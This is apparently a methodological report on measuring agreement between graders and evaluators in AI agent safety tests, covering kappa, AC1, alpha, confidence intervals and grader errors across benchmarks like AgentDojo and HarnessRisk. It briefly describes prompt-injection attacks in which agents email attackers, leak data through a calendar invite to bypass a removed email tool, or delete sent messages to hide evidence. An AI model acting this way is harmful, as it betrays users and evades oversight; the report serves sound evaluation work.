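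Do and colleagues chose Gemini-3-Flash as their main grader for its high average agreement. Based on Gemini's verdicts, the benchmark reports environment violations in up to 53% of runs for one combination of agent and model. Those verdicts may well be sound, but the check can't confirm them because it contained only one human-labelled violation, which Gemini missed.

Kappa can be well above zero in such studies. On a third measure, whether agents read the files they needed and no others, Gemini's raw agreement with the humans was 96.5% and DeepSeek's was 85.0%. Their kappas were 0.85 and −0.01. Both graders were compared with the same human labels, roughly one in seven of which were the less common kind, so the difference in kappa reflects a difference between the graders. A reader who saw only the raw percentages would probably have considered both graders acceptable.

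The same difficulty arises when nearly every attack succeeds. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) attacked a small, deliberately weak chat model and had three language models judge whether its answers were failures. Any two judges agreed on 80% to 87% of answers, yet kappa ranged from −0.05 to −0.11. (The paper states 45 prompts, but the percentages fit 30.) The rare verdict was "the model resisted". One judge gave it once and another three times, never for the same prompt. Their positive agreement was 0.93 and their negative agreement was zero, so a developer would have received nearly the same list of successful attacks from both judges, but entirely different lists of resisted ones. Khandelwal recommends breaking disagreements down by type of task, which shows where judges disagree, as kappa does not. All seven prompts that split the judges were about following instructions or using tools,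 and none was about reasoning.

### The dispute over kappa

Many researchers consider it a defect of kappa that it can be low when raw agreement is high. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this pattern as a paradox in 1990, and it has led several recent studies of language models to use other statistics. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for sets of examples that should nearly all have the same label, and reports raw agreement and two alternatives instead. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) found that kappa varied widely, and even fell below zero, when almost all ratings were in one category.

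The most popular alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two verdicts, with π as the average of the two evaluators' success rates, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives a formula that reduces to

*P*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)

AC1's chance agreement never exceeds 0.5, and it falls towards zero as one verdict becomes rare, while kappa's approaches 1. The two coefficients can therefore differ widely on the same data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and their answers had a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846.

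The examples from this section show what AC1 does with attack outcomes.

| Scenarios | Successes for each evaluator | Shared | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 5 | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 10 | 0 | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 72 | 52 | 60% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 72 | 44 | 44% | −0.39 | 0.06 |

AC1 is 0.96 for two evaluators who do not agree on a single successful attack. It is only slightly higher for two who share half of their successes, because nearly all of the agreement is on the hundreds of attacks that failed for both. For Claude's verdicts on environment integrity in the coding-agent study, AC1 would be 0.98.

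Another alternative is PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). When there are only two possible verdicts, it equals 2*P*ₒ − 1, so it is raw agreement on a different scale and adds no information.

Critics of kappa rightly point out that it depends on the mix of scenarios as well as on the people or models giving the verdicts. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flag 2% of failed ones, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.78 if half of the attacks succeed, but 0.42 if 2% do. So a lower kappa doesn't show that one pair of evaluators is less careful than another pair who tested a more vulnerable agent.

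But the fall from 0.78 to 0.42 reflects a real change in the graders' lists of successful attacks. When only 2% of attacks succeed, more than half of the attacks on each list are false alarms, and the two lists overlap much less. AC1 also changes, rising from 0.78 to 0.95 as the lists get worse.

AC1 may be a reasonable choice for judging whether two annotators apply a label consistently across a large and mostly uneventful dataset. It should not be used to judge whether two evaluators found the same working attacks, because it is highest when it is least informative about those attacks. Kappa and positive agreement measure that more directly, if the counts are large enough. AC1 values should not be interpreted on the Landis and Koch scale, since *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that they are not comparable with kappas.

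Kappa is exactly zero whenever one annotator gives every item the same label and the other uses both labels, regardless of which items the other gives each label. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for sets of items where one annotator did this. If one evaluator records no successful attacks, a kappa of zero means only that there is no overlap to measure.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside two chance-corrected statistics because safety labels are often lopsided. This is sensible, but reporting the four counts is better, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them and they take up less space than a discussion of coefficients.

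### More evaluators, missing verdicts and partial success

Cohen's kappa applies when two evaluators both judge every scenario using unordered categories. Other designs need other statistics, and the guides by James and by Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, largely agree on which ones to use.

| Design | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Two evaluators, success or failure, no gaps | Cohen's kappa |
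| Two evaluators, ordered grades, no gaps | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more evaluators, success or failure, the same number of verdicts on every scenario | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more evaluators, ordered grades | Krippendorff's alpha with a distance between grades |
| Some verdicts missing | Krippendorff's alpha |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on each scenario as the share of pairs of evaluators who agree. If three institutes test a scenario and the attack succeeds for two of them, one of the three pairs agrees, so the scenario counts as one third. The average over all scenarios replaces the raw agreement, *P*ₒ, and the expected agreement is calculated from all evaluators' pooled verdicts. An overall value can hide one institute that disagrees with all the others, so kappa is worth calculating for each pair too.

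Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average observed disagreement between pairs of verdicts on the same scenario, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the verdicts were shuffled among scenarios. Alpha can use any scenario that at least two evaluators completed. For two evaluators with complete, unordered labels, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa. James calls them equivalent, but they differ slightly because alpha pools the evaluators' verdicts and makes a small correction for sample size. In the example with 66 shared successes, alpha is 0.704 and kappa is 0.702.

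Alpha does not remove the bias from dropping unfinished runs, which can make agreement on the remaining scenarios look too high.

An unweighted kappa ignores the order of grades such as full, partial and no compliance, so it counts "full" against "partial" as the same disagreement as "full" against "none". A weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. On a three-grade scale, a one-step disagreement counts half as much as a two-step disagreement with linear weights, and a quarter as much with quadratic weights. Krippendorff's alpha handles grades in a similar way, using a distance such as the squared difference between scores, which *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses for ratings from 1 to 5.

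How the analyst handles "partial" can matter more than the choice of statistic. Suppose two evaluators grade the same 100 scenarios as follows.

| | Second: full | Second: partial | Second: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: full | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| First: partial | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| First: none | 0 | 4 | 42 |

The evaluators nearly always agree on whether the agent did anything wrong, but they often disagree on whether it completed the harmful action. These two judgments can support very different conclusions.

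| Treatment of "partial" | ASR (first, second) | Value of kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failed attack | 34%, 32% | 0.41 |
| Separate grade, unweighted | – | 0.50 |
| Separate grade, linear weights | – | 0.66 |
| Separate grade, quadratic weights | – | 0.79 |
| Counts as a successful attack | 54%, 56% | 0.88 |

An evaluator could describe the agreement as anything from "moderate" to "almost perfect" without changing a verdict, depending on how partial success is counted. Evaluators should therefore decide how to count it before they compare results, based on which step causes the harm. If looking up an attacker's account number does no damage until money moves, partial compliance belongs with failure, and 0.41 is the relevant figure. If the test concerns leaked data, the first step may cause all the harm, in which case partial compliance belongs with success.

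Refusals of the entire task have no obvious place on this scale, so any weights for them would be arbitrary. Calculating an unweighted kappa with refusals as their own category avoids this problem, as does comparing refusals separately.

### Is Cohen's kappa the wrong statistic for agents?

Caban, a researcher at the software company Red Hat, argues that Cohen's kappa is "structurally wrong" for most evaluations of agents. He points out that kappa requires the same two raters on every item, whereas evaluations often use changing pools of language models or crowd workers, or graders made up of several interacting models. He says that applying kappa to those designs gives "a mathematically invalid result".

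The claim does not cover the comparison at the centre of this report. Two organisations that each give one verdict on every scenario are two fixed raters, and Caban's own selection rules prescribe Cohen's kappa for two fixed raters with complete success-or-failure labels. He cites WebArena Verified, a re-audit of 812 web tasks in which fixed pairs of annotators reached an overall kappa of 0.83, as an example of correct use. (They were labelling flaws in the tasks and not the outcomes of runs.)

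The formula still works when an organisation's verdicts come from a rotating team, because it needs only two columns of verdicts. The result then measures agreement between two organisations' procedures, including all their internal variation, and gives no information about any individual annotator. Agreement between procedures is usually what someone needs to know when deciding whether to trust a second organisation's test. Calling the formula invalid in this case therefore seems too strong, although an analyst who wants to know how consistent the annotators are does need Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

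These statistics can be validly calculated on repeated runs of one model if the result is reported as self-agreement. Reporting it as agreement between raters would be misleading. Caban also objects to this use because there is no second rater, but medical researchers routinely calculate these statistics from one rater's repeated readings. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, for example, compares each doctor's first and second reading of the same scans with Cohen's kappa and AC1.

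To find out what researchers do in practice, Caban examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and related topics from 2022 to 2026.

| What the paper reports | Papers |
|---|---|
| No agreement statistic | 26 |
| A statistic that does not fit the design | 11 |
| Raw agreement only | 5 |
| A suitable statistic, incompletely reported | 2 |
| A suitable statistic with a rationale | 11 |

His main finding is that 26 papers (47%) report no chance-corrected statistic. By his own count the total should be 31 (56%), because another five papers report only raw agreement. One of the mismatches is an unweighted kappa of 0.767 on a three-step scale.

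The broader figure of 80%, which covers papers that use an unsuitable statistic, an incomplete one or none, is much less certain. Three language models independently classified the same papers. They and Caban largely agreed on which statistic each paper reported (alpha = 0.834) but only weakly on whether it was used correctly (0.549), and their estimates of misuse ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Caban also chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five of them contain no ratings. Some of the best-known benchmarks among the 26 use code to grade runs, so they had no second rater to compare. The survey is good evidence that agreement statistics are often missing from prominent papers but, as Caban acknowledges, it can't give a rate for the whole field.

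### How many scenarios are enough

An agreement statistic from a small test can be far from the value that a larger one would give, and James urges researchers to publish a confidence interval with it. For kappa, an approximate standard error is

SE(κ) ≈ √[*P*ₒ(1 − *P*ₒ) / *n*] / (1 − *P*ₑ)

and the 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors either side. Take 31 scenarios, a 72% ASR for both evaluators and a raw agreement of 60%, which is close to chance. The numerator is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 31) = 0.088. Dividing by 1 − 0.597 = 0.403 gives a standard error of 0.218, and so an interval of about ±0.43.

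With 31 scenarios, a kappa near zero is compatible with anything from agreement substantially worse than chance to "moderate" agreement. The width of the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios, so halving it takes four times as many scenarios.

| Scenarios | Interval at 60% raw agreement | Interval at 88% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | ±0.43 | ±0.28 |
| 100 | ±0.24 | ±0.16 |
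| 144 (AgentDojo's bank) | ±0.20 | ±0.13 |
| 629 (all of AgentDojo) | ±0.09 | ±0.06 |

These figures assume a 72% ASR, and a lower ASR makes the kappa estimate less precise. In the example with 500 scenarios and 10 successes for each evaluator, the formula gives a kappa of 0.49 ± 0.31, even though the test is almost as large as AgentDojo. Most of the information about agreement comes from just 15 scenarios, those in which at least one evaluator had a success.

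Published intervals can be just as wide. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on thousands of recorded incidents. They found a kappa of about 0.20, with a 90% interval that included zero. The interval was wide despite the large number of incidents because the two rankings covered only a short list of risks.

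The formula treats the two success rates as if they were known exactly, and it is unreliable when either is close to 0% or 100%. A better general method is the bootstrap, which uses the data to imitate repeated sampling:

1. Draw *n* scenarios at random from the *n* in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep both evaluators' verdicts with each scenario, and calculate kappa and positive agreement for the new set.
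3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

It is essential to draw whole scenarios. Resampling each evaluator's verdicts separately would destroy the pairing and produce a distribution centred near chance.

The method assumes independent scenarios, but scenarios in safety tests are often related. A benchmark may contain five wordings of the same attack, which tend to succeed or fail together. The bootstrap should draw whole families of such scenarios. Suppose 100 scenarios consist of 20 families of five, and within each family the pairs of verdicts are identical. The test then contains only 20 independent pieces of evidence, so the proper interval is √5, or about 2.2, times as wide as the one for 100 independent scenarios. At 60% raw agreement, it grows from ±0.24 to ±0.53. Real families usually fall between full independence and identical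 verdicts.

AgentDojo is harder to handle, because each of its 144 banking scenarios shares a task with eight others and an attacker goal with fifteen others. A cautious analyst can run the bootstrap twice, resampling tasks the first time and attacker goals the second, and report the wider interval. That interval is still rough because there are only nine goals.

Resampling cannot add rare successes that the test did not produce. In the coding-agent study, the one environment violation that the humans found would be absent from about 37% of bootstrap samples. If two evaluators share no successes, every bootstrap sample also has a positive agreement of zero, so the interval has zero width. The "rule of three" is a simple alternative. If none of *m* independent cases has a property, the true share could plausibly be as high as 3/*m*. Gemini and the human majority together flagged 15 runs for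 environment violations, but no run was flagged by both, so the true overlap could still be as high as about 20% of flagged runs.

These intervals all apply to scenarios sampled from a larger pool. If a bank cares only about twelve particular attacks, those attacks aren't a sample, and adding other kinds of scenarios wouldn't help. The bank is uncertain whether the same twelve attacks would have the same outcomes if both evaluators ran them again.

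## Finding out how much the graders disagree

Two evaluators can label each other's trajectories to find out how much of their disagreement comes from grading. This doesn't require running the agent again, but measuring random variation or the effect of the set-up does, so it makes sense to check the graders first.

### Exchanging trajectories

Suppose two evaluators have each run the same 200 scenarios against the same agent. They exchange trajectories without labels, and each applies its own grader, unchanged, to all 400. Every trajectory then has two verdicts, and any difference between them comes from the graders.

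The evaluators should label both sets because a grader may work well only on the kind of trajectory its owner produces. For example, a grader that needs a list of final account balances can't grade a record that stops at the last tool call. If the graders agree on 95% of one evaluator's trajectories and 75% of the other's, the gap probably comes from a difference in what the records contain or in how the agent behaved.

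When one grader labels both evaluators' runs, each scenario has two verdicts under a single rule, so most of the remaining disagreement comes from chance or set-up. Suppose the original verdicts matched on 70% of scenarios. If the match rate rises to 85% whichever grader labels both sets, the graders caused much of the original disagreement. If it stays near 70%, they probably didn't. Trying both graders matters because one that labels nearly every run a success will make any two tests look alike.

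Human annotators and language models should each label without seeing the other's verdicts. In the fraud and data-leakage part of the international joint exercise, the organisers responded to feedback from an earlier round by keeping the models' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, to avoid influencing the human annotators. But Seah and colleagues also say the verdicts were available for reference, and an annotator who looked them up would probably have agreed with them more often.

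A language-model grader should label some trajectories twice, because a grader whose own labels vary can't agree perfectly with another grader. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested language models as graders of chat answers and had 16 of them repeat their judgments at temperature zero. Self-agreement averaged 0.94 on one benchmark and 0.91 on a harder one.

Measuring disagreement doesn't show which grader is right. To find that out, the evaluators need reference verdicts for a sample of trajectories, either from people who read the whole record or from code that inspects the final state. The sample has to include trajectories on which the graders agreed, as a little algebra shows.

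### How often two imperfect graders agree

Let *r* be the share of trajectories in which the attack really succeeded. A grader catches a share *s* of these successes and recognises a share *t* of the failures, so it reports an attack success rate (ASR) of

*q* = *rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *t*)

Two graders agree on a real success if both catch it or both miss it, and on a real failure if both recognise it or both mistake it for a success. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, their raw agreement is

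*P*ₒ = *r*[*s*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)] + (1 − *r*)[*t*₁*t*₂ + (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂)]

Suppose 72% of attacks really succeed, and each grader catches 90% of the successes and recognises 80% of the failures. Each reports an ASR of 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 70.4%, which is close to the truth and identical for both. Their raw agreement is

0.72 × (0.81 + 0.01) + 0.28 × (0.64 + 0.04) = 78.1%

Unrelated verdicts with the same rates would match on 58.3% of trajectories, so kappa is only 0.47.

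Each grader labels 87% of trajectories correctly and has a kappa of 0.69 with the truth. Kappa between the graders is lower because either grader's errors can make them disagree. If both graders report roughly the right ASR and make independent errors, their kappa is about the product of their separate kappas with the truth, here 0.69 × 0.69. A kappa of 0.47 between two graders is therefore no cause for alarm if each has a kappa of 0.69 with human labels.

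The same two graders do much worse when few attacks succeed. If the true rate is 2%, each reports an ASR of 21.4%, because false alarms on the many failed attacks far outnumber the few successes. Kappa falls to 0.06. Two evaluators would publish the same ASR, more than ten times the true rate, even though their lists of successful attacks would overlap little more than they would by chance.

### Errors that both graders make

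The two graders' errors are probably not independent. Two language models may have been trained on similar text, their prompts may share an ambiguous rule, and some trajectories are hard for anyone to judge. Suppose that on half of the trajectories, picked at random, the second grader repeats the first one's verdict, right or wrong. Its error rates stay the same, but it agrees with the first grader more often.

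| Share of verdicts copied | Accuracy of each grader | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 78% | 0.47 | 2% |
| Half | 87% | 89% | 0.74 | 8% |
| All | 87% | 100% | 1.00 | 13% |

High agreement can therefore mean that both graders are good or that they make the same mistakes, and the verdicts alone don't show which. If people settle only the disputed trajectories, they will miss the mistakes that both graders make. In the middle row, that would leave 73 wrong verdicts in every 1,000.

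A better plan is to sample each kind of outcome separately and weight each result by how common that outcome is. In the first row, where errors are independent, 1,000 trajectories would divide roughly as follows.

| Verdicts | Trajectories | Real successes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Success from both graders | 594 | 98% |
| Graders disagree | 219 | 59% |
| Failure from both graders | 186 | 4% |

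If people checked a random 50 trajectories from each group, they could multiply each group's size by the share of real successes they found, then add the results to estimate the total number of successes. On average, this gives the true success rate of 72%, which neither grader reported. For a well-defended agent, people should do most of their checking in the last group, because any success that both graders missed will be among hundreds of failures. By the rule of three, even if they find no missed successes in 100 of those trajectories, up to 3% of the group could still be missed successes.

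*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) contains a small example of shared errors. The study graded the severity of runs in AgentDojo's office scenarios from 0 to 6, based on the worst thing the agent did. Level 0 means no harm, level 3 an irreversible action that affects only the user, such as deleting a file, and level 4 an effect on someone else, such as an email to the attacker. Level 5 means the agent gave someone new access, and level 6 means a chain of increasingly harmful actions. Code assigned each run a level based on the tool calls and the attacker's stated goal. Three language models from different companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then graded 188 of the runs from a plain description of the same calls.

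Krippendorff's alpha among the three models was 0.91, and they gave the same level as the code on 86% to 97% of runs. But all three put every level 6 chain at level 4, because they detected the email to the attacker but missed the escalation. Since alpha compared the models only with each other, it counted this shared mistake as perfect agreement.

Only three of the runs were such chains, too few to show how often the models would miss them in general. The alpha is also less impressive than it looks, because 173 of the 188 runs were at level 0 or level 4 by the code's labels. It mostly shows that the models can tell an agent that did nothing wrong from one that contacted the attacker, and is little evidence about the rest of the scale. The models made some errors even in that easier task, mainly by treating an ordinary external message as part of the attack.

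### What published validation figures show

The most direct figure for grader agreement on attack success in software agents comes from *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 128 cases in which an agent does legitimate work with a file, message or setting that an attacker has tampered with. In one, the agent must set up a search index, but the supplied instructions call for a plain-text password and sharing with the entire workspace. GPT-5.4 grades each run. The team checked its verdicts on 360 trajectories against those of code written for each case, which tests for effects such as a changed setting. The two agreed on 89.7% of trajectories, with a kappa of 0.77.

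That leaves about 37 trajectories on which they disagreed, even though the grader had information that made agreement easier: the attacker's goal, the conditions that the code tests for and a record of what had changed in the environment. Another evaluator's grader, with only the conversation and its own definition of success, would probably match the code less often. If two graders each had a kappa of 0.77 with the truth and made independent errors, their kappa with each other would be about 0.6.

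A 10% disagreement matters more when the rate being measured is low. Attack success in HarnessRisk ranged from 12.6% to 80.9% across combinations of model and agent software, and grading errors of this size can't account for that gap. But if the grader and the code also disagreed on 10% of runs for the safest combination, that would be nearly as many runs as the grader counted as successful attacks. The published check pools all the combinations, so it doesn't show how often the two disagreed on the safest one.

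Agreement was lower when the label required more interpretation. The team also compared GPT-5.4's labels with human labels on 300 trajectories. Two people labelled the trajectories independently, without seeing the model's verdicts, and a third resolved their differences. Kappa was 0.65 for whether the attack left a lasting effect, such as a poisoned memory, and 0.69 for whether the agent had explicitly recognised the danger.

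Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of graders, with 21 models and about 541,000 judgments, but none of it involved agents. The graders mostly chose the better of two chat answers. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of such comparisons, raw agreement with human experts was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap of 34 to 41 percentage points to chance agreement and recommend kappa as the main figure.

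The recommendation is sound, but chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, since the possible verdicts are the first answer, the second and a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 85%, which with that baseline would give a kappa of about 0.77, but its actual kappa was 0.51, the best in the study. The rest of the gap is probably there because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa includes them. On RewardBench, where every comparison has a winner, the same model had a raw agreement of 96% and a kappa of 0.90, close to what correcting for chance would give. In agent tests, unfinished runs and "can't tell" labels could cause the same confusion, so evaluators need to calculate both statistics on the same trajectories.

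Two other results carry over better to agents. The first is that a grader could do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether graders can identify the objectively correct answer. A validation figure from chat answers is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will grade trajectories. The second is that a consistent grader can still be inaccurate. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement in the study, 0.99, but it chose answers in one position 19 percentage points more often than an even split. Position bias of this kind doesn't arise when a grader sees one trajectory at a time, but the grader can still make other errors just as consistently.

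### Model graders and human annotators in the joint exercise

The fraud and data-leakage part of the joint exercise is the broadest published comparison of model graders with human annotators on agent trajectories. It had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two models acted as agents, and two others, Model C and Model D, graded the results. Model C is large and has closed weights. Model D is smaller, and its developer claims support only for English. Seah and colleagues report a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a grader and the human annotators disagreed about whether the agent passed.

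| Grader | Lowest rate for any language | Highest rate for any language |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 15% | 36% |
| Model D | 23% | 41% |

A discrepancy of 41% is close to chance. The agents passed roughly 35% of tasks overall. If a grader also passed 35% but its verdicts were unrelated to the human ones, the two would disagree on about 46% of tasks. Assuming equal pass rates, a discrepancy of 41% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.1 and one of 15% to about 0.67.

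Both graders had their highest discrepancy rates in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most combinations of risk and task type, although the order of the three varied. Factors other than the graders' command of each language probably contributed: different institutes annotated different languages, some annotators were more willing than others to mark a task as impossible to assess, and faulty translations sometimes broke the tools. Each agent also attempted each task only once per language, so a gap of a few points between two languages is weak evidence of a real difference.

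The model graders were more lenient than people in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. An evaluator who relied on these graders alone would tend to rate an agent as safer than people did in most languages and less safe in Mandarin, and comparisons between languages would partly reflect grading errors. South Korea's institute had a similar problem when it used the same two graders to compare models of different sizes. One large model passed fewer fraud tasks than a smaller model from the same family, and the institute could not tell whether the larger model was less safe or the graders had mislabelled some runs.

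Some disagreements began with how the graders classified the task. Under the grading prompt, the model had to decide what kind of task it was looking at before judging the outcome. Its classification can reverse the grade, because an agent passes if it refuses a malicious request but fails if it refuses a legitimate one. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. People recognised the request as malicious, but the graders classified it as benign. The organisers already knew each task's type, so France's institute wrote an alternative prompt that covers only the outcome and tried it on one model as a proof of concept. Any evaluator can easily make the same change.

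Other disagreements were about where harm begins. Some agents started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask the user a question. The annotators failed them for partial compliance, while some graders passed them because the harmful act was incomplete. The evaluators could settle this difference in rules by agreeing on a definition. A third kind of disagreement came from plain error, as when a grader noted that the agent had begun the task and then labelled the run an outright refusal.

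The discrepancy rate also misses some disagreement because it compares only pass and fail. If the annotators decided that an agent had partly carried out a harmful task and the grader decided that it had completed the task, both verdicts were "fail" and counted as agreement. For tasks with a planted instruction, "fail" also includes refusing the user's legitimate request, so a grader that reported a theft would count as agreeing with annotators who saw only an unhelpful refusal. Evaluators who want to know whether they found the same weakness also need to compare failure types.

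Human labels also have limits as a reference. Seah and colleagues describe two tasks on which reasonable people could differ: unblocking a website, and sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. No grader can reliably match the human verdict on tasks like these unless someone first decides what the right behaviour is. Seah and colleagues recommend settling the pass and fail conditions of ambiguous tasks before annotation starts.

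### Reading the text or checking the final state

Two graders that use different evidence can disagree even when each is correct by its own standard, as in the earlier customer-service example, where a polite conversation passed but the database check failed. The choice of evidence affects safety tests in several ways, and the published results seem at first to conflict.

*When Scanners Lie*, the comparison described earlier, found that Garak's built-in graders, which mostly match patterns, did badly. They disagreed with a language-model grader on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories. That threshold is low, because even the study's own reference model differed on 7% of 200 responses from labels that one of the researchers assigned by hand. The six categories with more than 50% disagreement are stronger evidence. In one, called Misleading, the two kinds of grader disagreed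 on 97% of responses. Random errors can't explain that figure. The graders must have applied nearly opposite rules, because reversing every verdict of one would make them agree almost perfectly.

Erez and colleagues then used a third language model as the reference for the 22 unstable categories. The built-in graders matched it on 72% of responses and the language-model grader on 89%. Some of that advantage may come from shared errors, since the reference and the language-model grader both used a general definition of attack success. Of the reference model's 14 errors against the human labels, 10 were failed attacks that it counted as successes, mostly because it mistook partial compliance for full compliance. A grader that made the same mistake would have been scored as more accurate. All of these were also chat responses, where the text is the only evidence.

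Keyword matching did much better in a study of agents. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built teams of agents in which one member secretly tries to make another do something harmful, such as sending a fraudulent message. For each harmful action, the benchmark includes keywords to look for in the relevant tool calls. On 100 randomly chosen trajectories, the keyword check agreed with human labels 98% of the time, while a language-model grader agreed with them 80% of the time.

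The model grader was often too literal. When the target action was to ask for credit card details and the agent asked for payment information, the grader recorded a failed attack. When agents debated the answer to a question, it made the opposite error and counted attempts at persuasion as successes even if nobody was persuaded. Nöther and colleagues also found its results unstable on long records. Newer models may well handle these cases better, and the HarnessRisk result suggests that a grader with explicit criteria can come closer to the reference.

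The two studies are compatible because they used keywords for different tasks. Garak matched patterns in free text to detect compliance or refusal, which a model can phrase in many ways. The agent benchmark matched keywords in tool calls to detect a known action, which can be expressed in only a few ways. A simple rule can therefore grade very well if the harmful action is specific and the evaluator knows where it will appear.

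Such a rule misses an attack that takes an unexpected route. Owiredu-Ashley tested a defence that removed the email tool from an agent's menu, and by AgentDojo's own check, the attack success rate fell from 40% to zero. But in one run, the agent put the attacker's message in a calendar event and invited the attacker's address. The check looked for an email, so it recorded a failed attack. Code that searched for the attacker's address in every tool call detected the leak.

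Even two pieces of code can disagree widely, because people choose the rule each one applies. In the same study's main test of GPT-4o mini without a defence, AgentDojo's check counted 24 successful attacks in 50 runs, while the severity code found a harmful action in 35. They therefore disagreed on at least 11 of the 50 runs (22%). This is probably partly because some attacks required the agent to send a message and then delete the evidence. An agent that only sent the message would fall short of the attacker's full goal but still cause harm.

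| Grader | Works well for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the agent's replies | Fixed strings that should never appear | Harm done through tools; unexpected wording |
| Language model that reads the trajectory | Harm that depends on meaning or context | Details in long records; chains of actions; effects that the record doesn't show |
| Rules applied to tool calls | Known actions with a named target | Targets that nobody listed; whether the call had any effect |
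| Code that checks the final state | Completed, lasting changes | Unexpected routes; harm that the agent later covers up; attempts that a control blocked |

The last row needs care when an attack ends with a deletion. If the agent emails a file to the attacker and then deletes the sent message, a check that looks only at the mailbox after the run may find nothing wrong, though the tool calls still show both steps. An evaluator should therefore base the final-state check on a log that the agent can't edit, or combine the check with a grader that reads the tool calls.

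Using both kinds of grader on every trajectory also lets human reviewers start with the cases where the graders disagree. If only the language model finds harm, the agent may have caused harm in a way the code's author did not expect, or the model may have raised a false alarm. If only the code finds harm, the agent may have made a damaging change that sounded harmless in the conversation. Agreement between the two is also more reassuring than agreement between two language models with similar prompts, because graders that use different evidence are less likely to make the same mistake.

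## Finding out how much the agent varies between runs

Two evaluators can run the same scenarios on the same agent with the same set-up and grader and still record successes on different scenarios, because the agent doesn't behave identically every time. Such disagreement isn't evidence that either evaluator made a mistake. To know how much to expect, an analyst needs to measure self-agreement, which is the agreement between one evaluator's results when it repeats the whole test unchanged.

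As described earlier, a small difference in wording can change the rest of a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured where repeated runs of coding agents first diverged. For one model at its usual temperature, the median pair of runs had diverged by the fifth token. At temperature zero, the median was the 56th token, still near the start.

In two runs at temperature zero, a model asked to change part of Django, a web framework, began with the same 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second looked through a whole directory and solved the task. Runs of an agent under attack could diverge in the same way if, for example, only one of them opened the poisoned file.

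### Self-agreement and success probabilities

Suppose the attack in scenario *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ* on each run, regardless of earlier results. Let *p* be the average of these probabilities and *v* their variance, which measures how much they differ between scenarios.

Two single runs of scenario *i* both succeed with probability *pᵢ*². Averaged over all scenarios, this is *p*² + *v*, by the definition of variance. In the same way, both runs fail on an average share (1 − *p*)² + *v* of the scenarios. The expected raw agreement is the sum:

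*P*ₒ = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² + 2*v*

The agreement expected from unrelated verdicts, *P*ₑ, is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². So *P*ₒ − *P*ₑ is 2*v*, and 1 − *P*ₑ is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing one by the other gives the kappa to expect in a large test:

κ = *v* / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

The denominator is the largest possible variance for probabilities that average *p*, reached only if each attack either always succeeds or always fails. Two agents with the same attack success rate (ASR) can therefore have very different self-agreement.

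| Success probabilities in 100 scenarios | ASR | Variance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 attacks succeed 72% of the time | 72% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 60 always succeed, 20 never do, 20 succeed 60% of the time | 72% | 0.154 | 90% | 0.76 |

A list of the attacks that succeeded against the agent in the first row doesn't identify its particular weaknesses, because the other 28 attacks were just as likely to succeed. Such a list is mostly reliable for the agent in the second row, because its runs disagree only on the 20 unstable scenarios, where two runs differ 48% of the time. For this agent, the variance is 0.6 × 1² + 0.2 × 0.6² − 0.72² = 0.154, and dividing by 0.72 × 0.28 gives 0.76.

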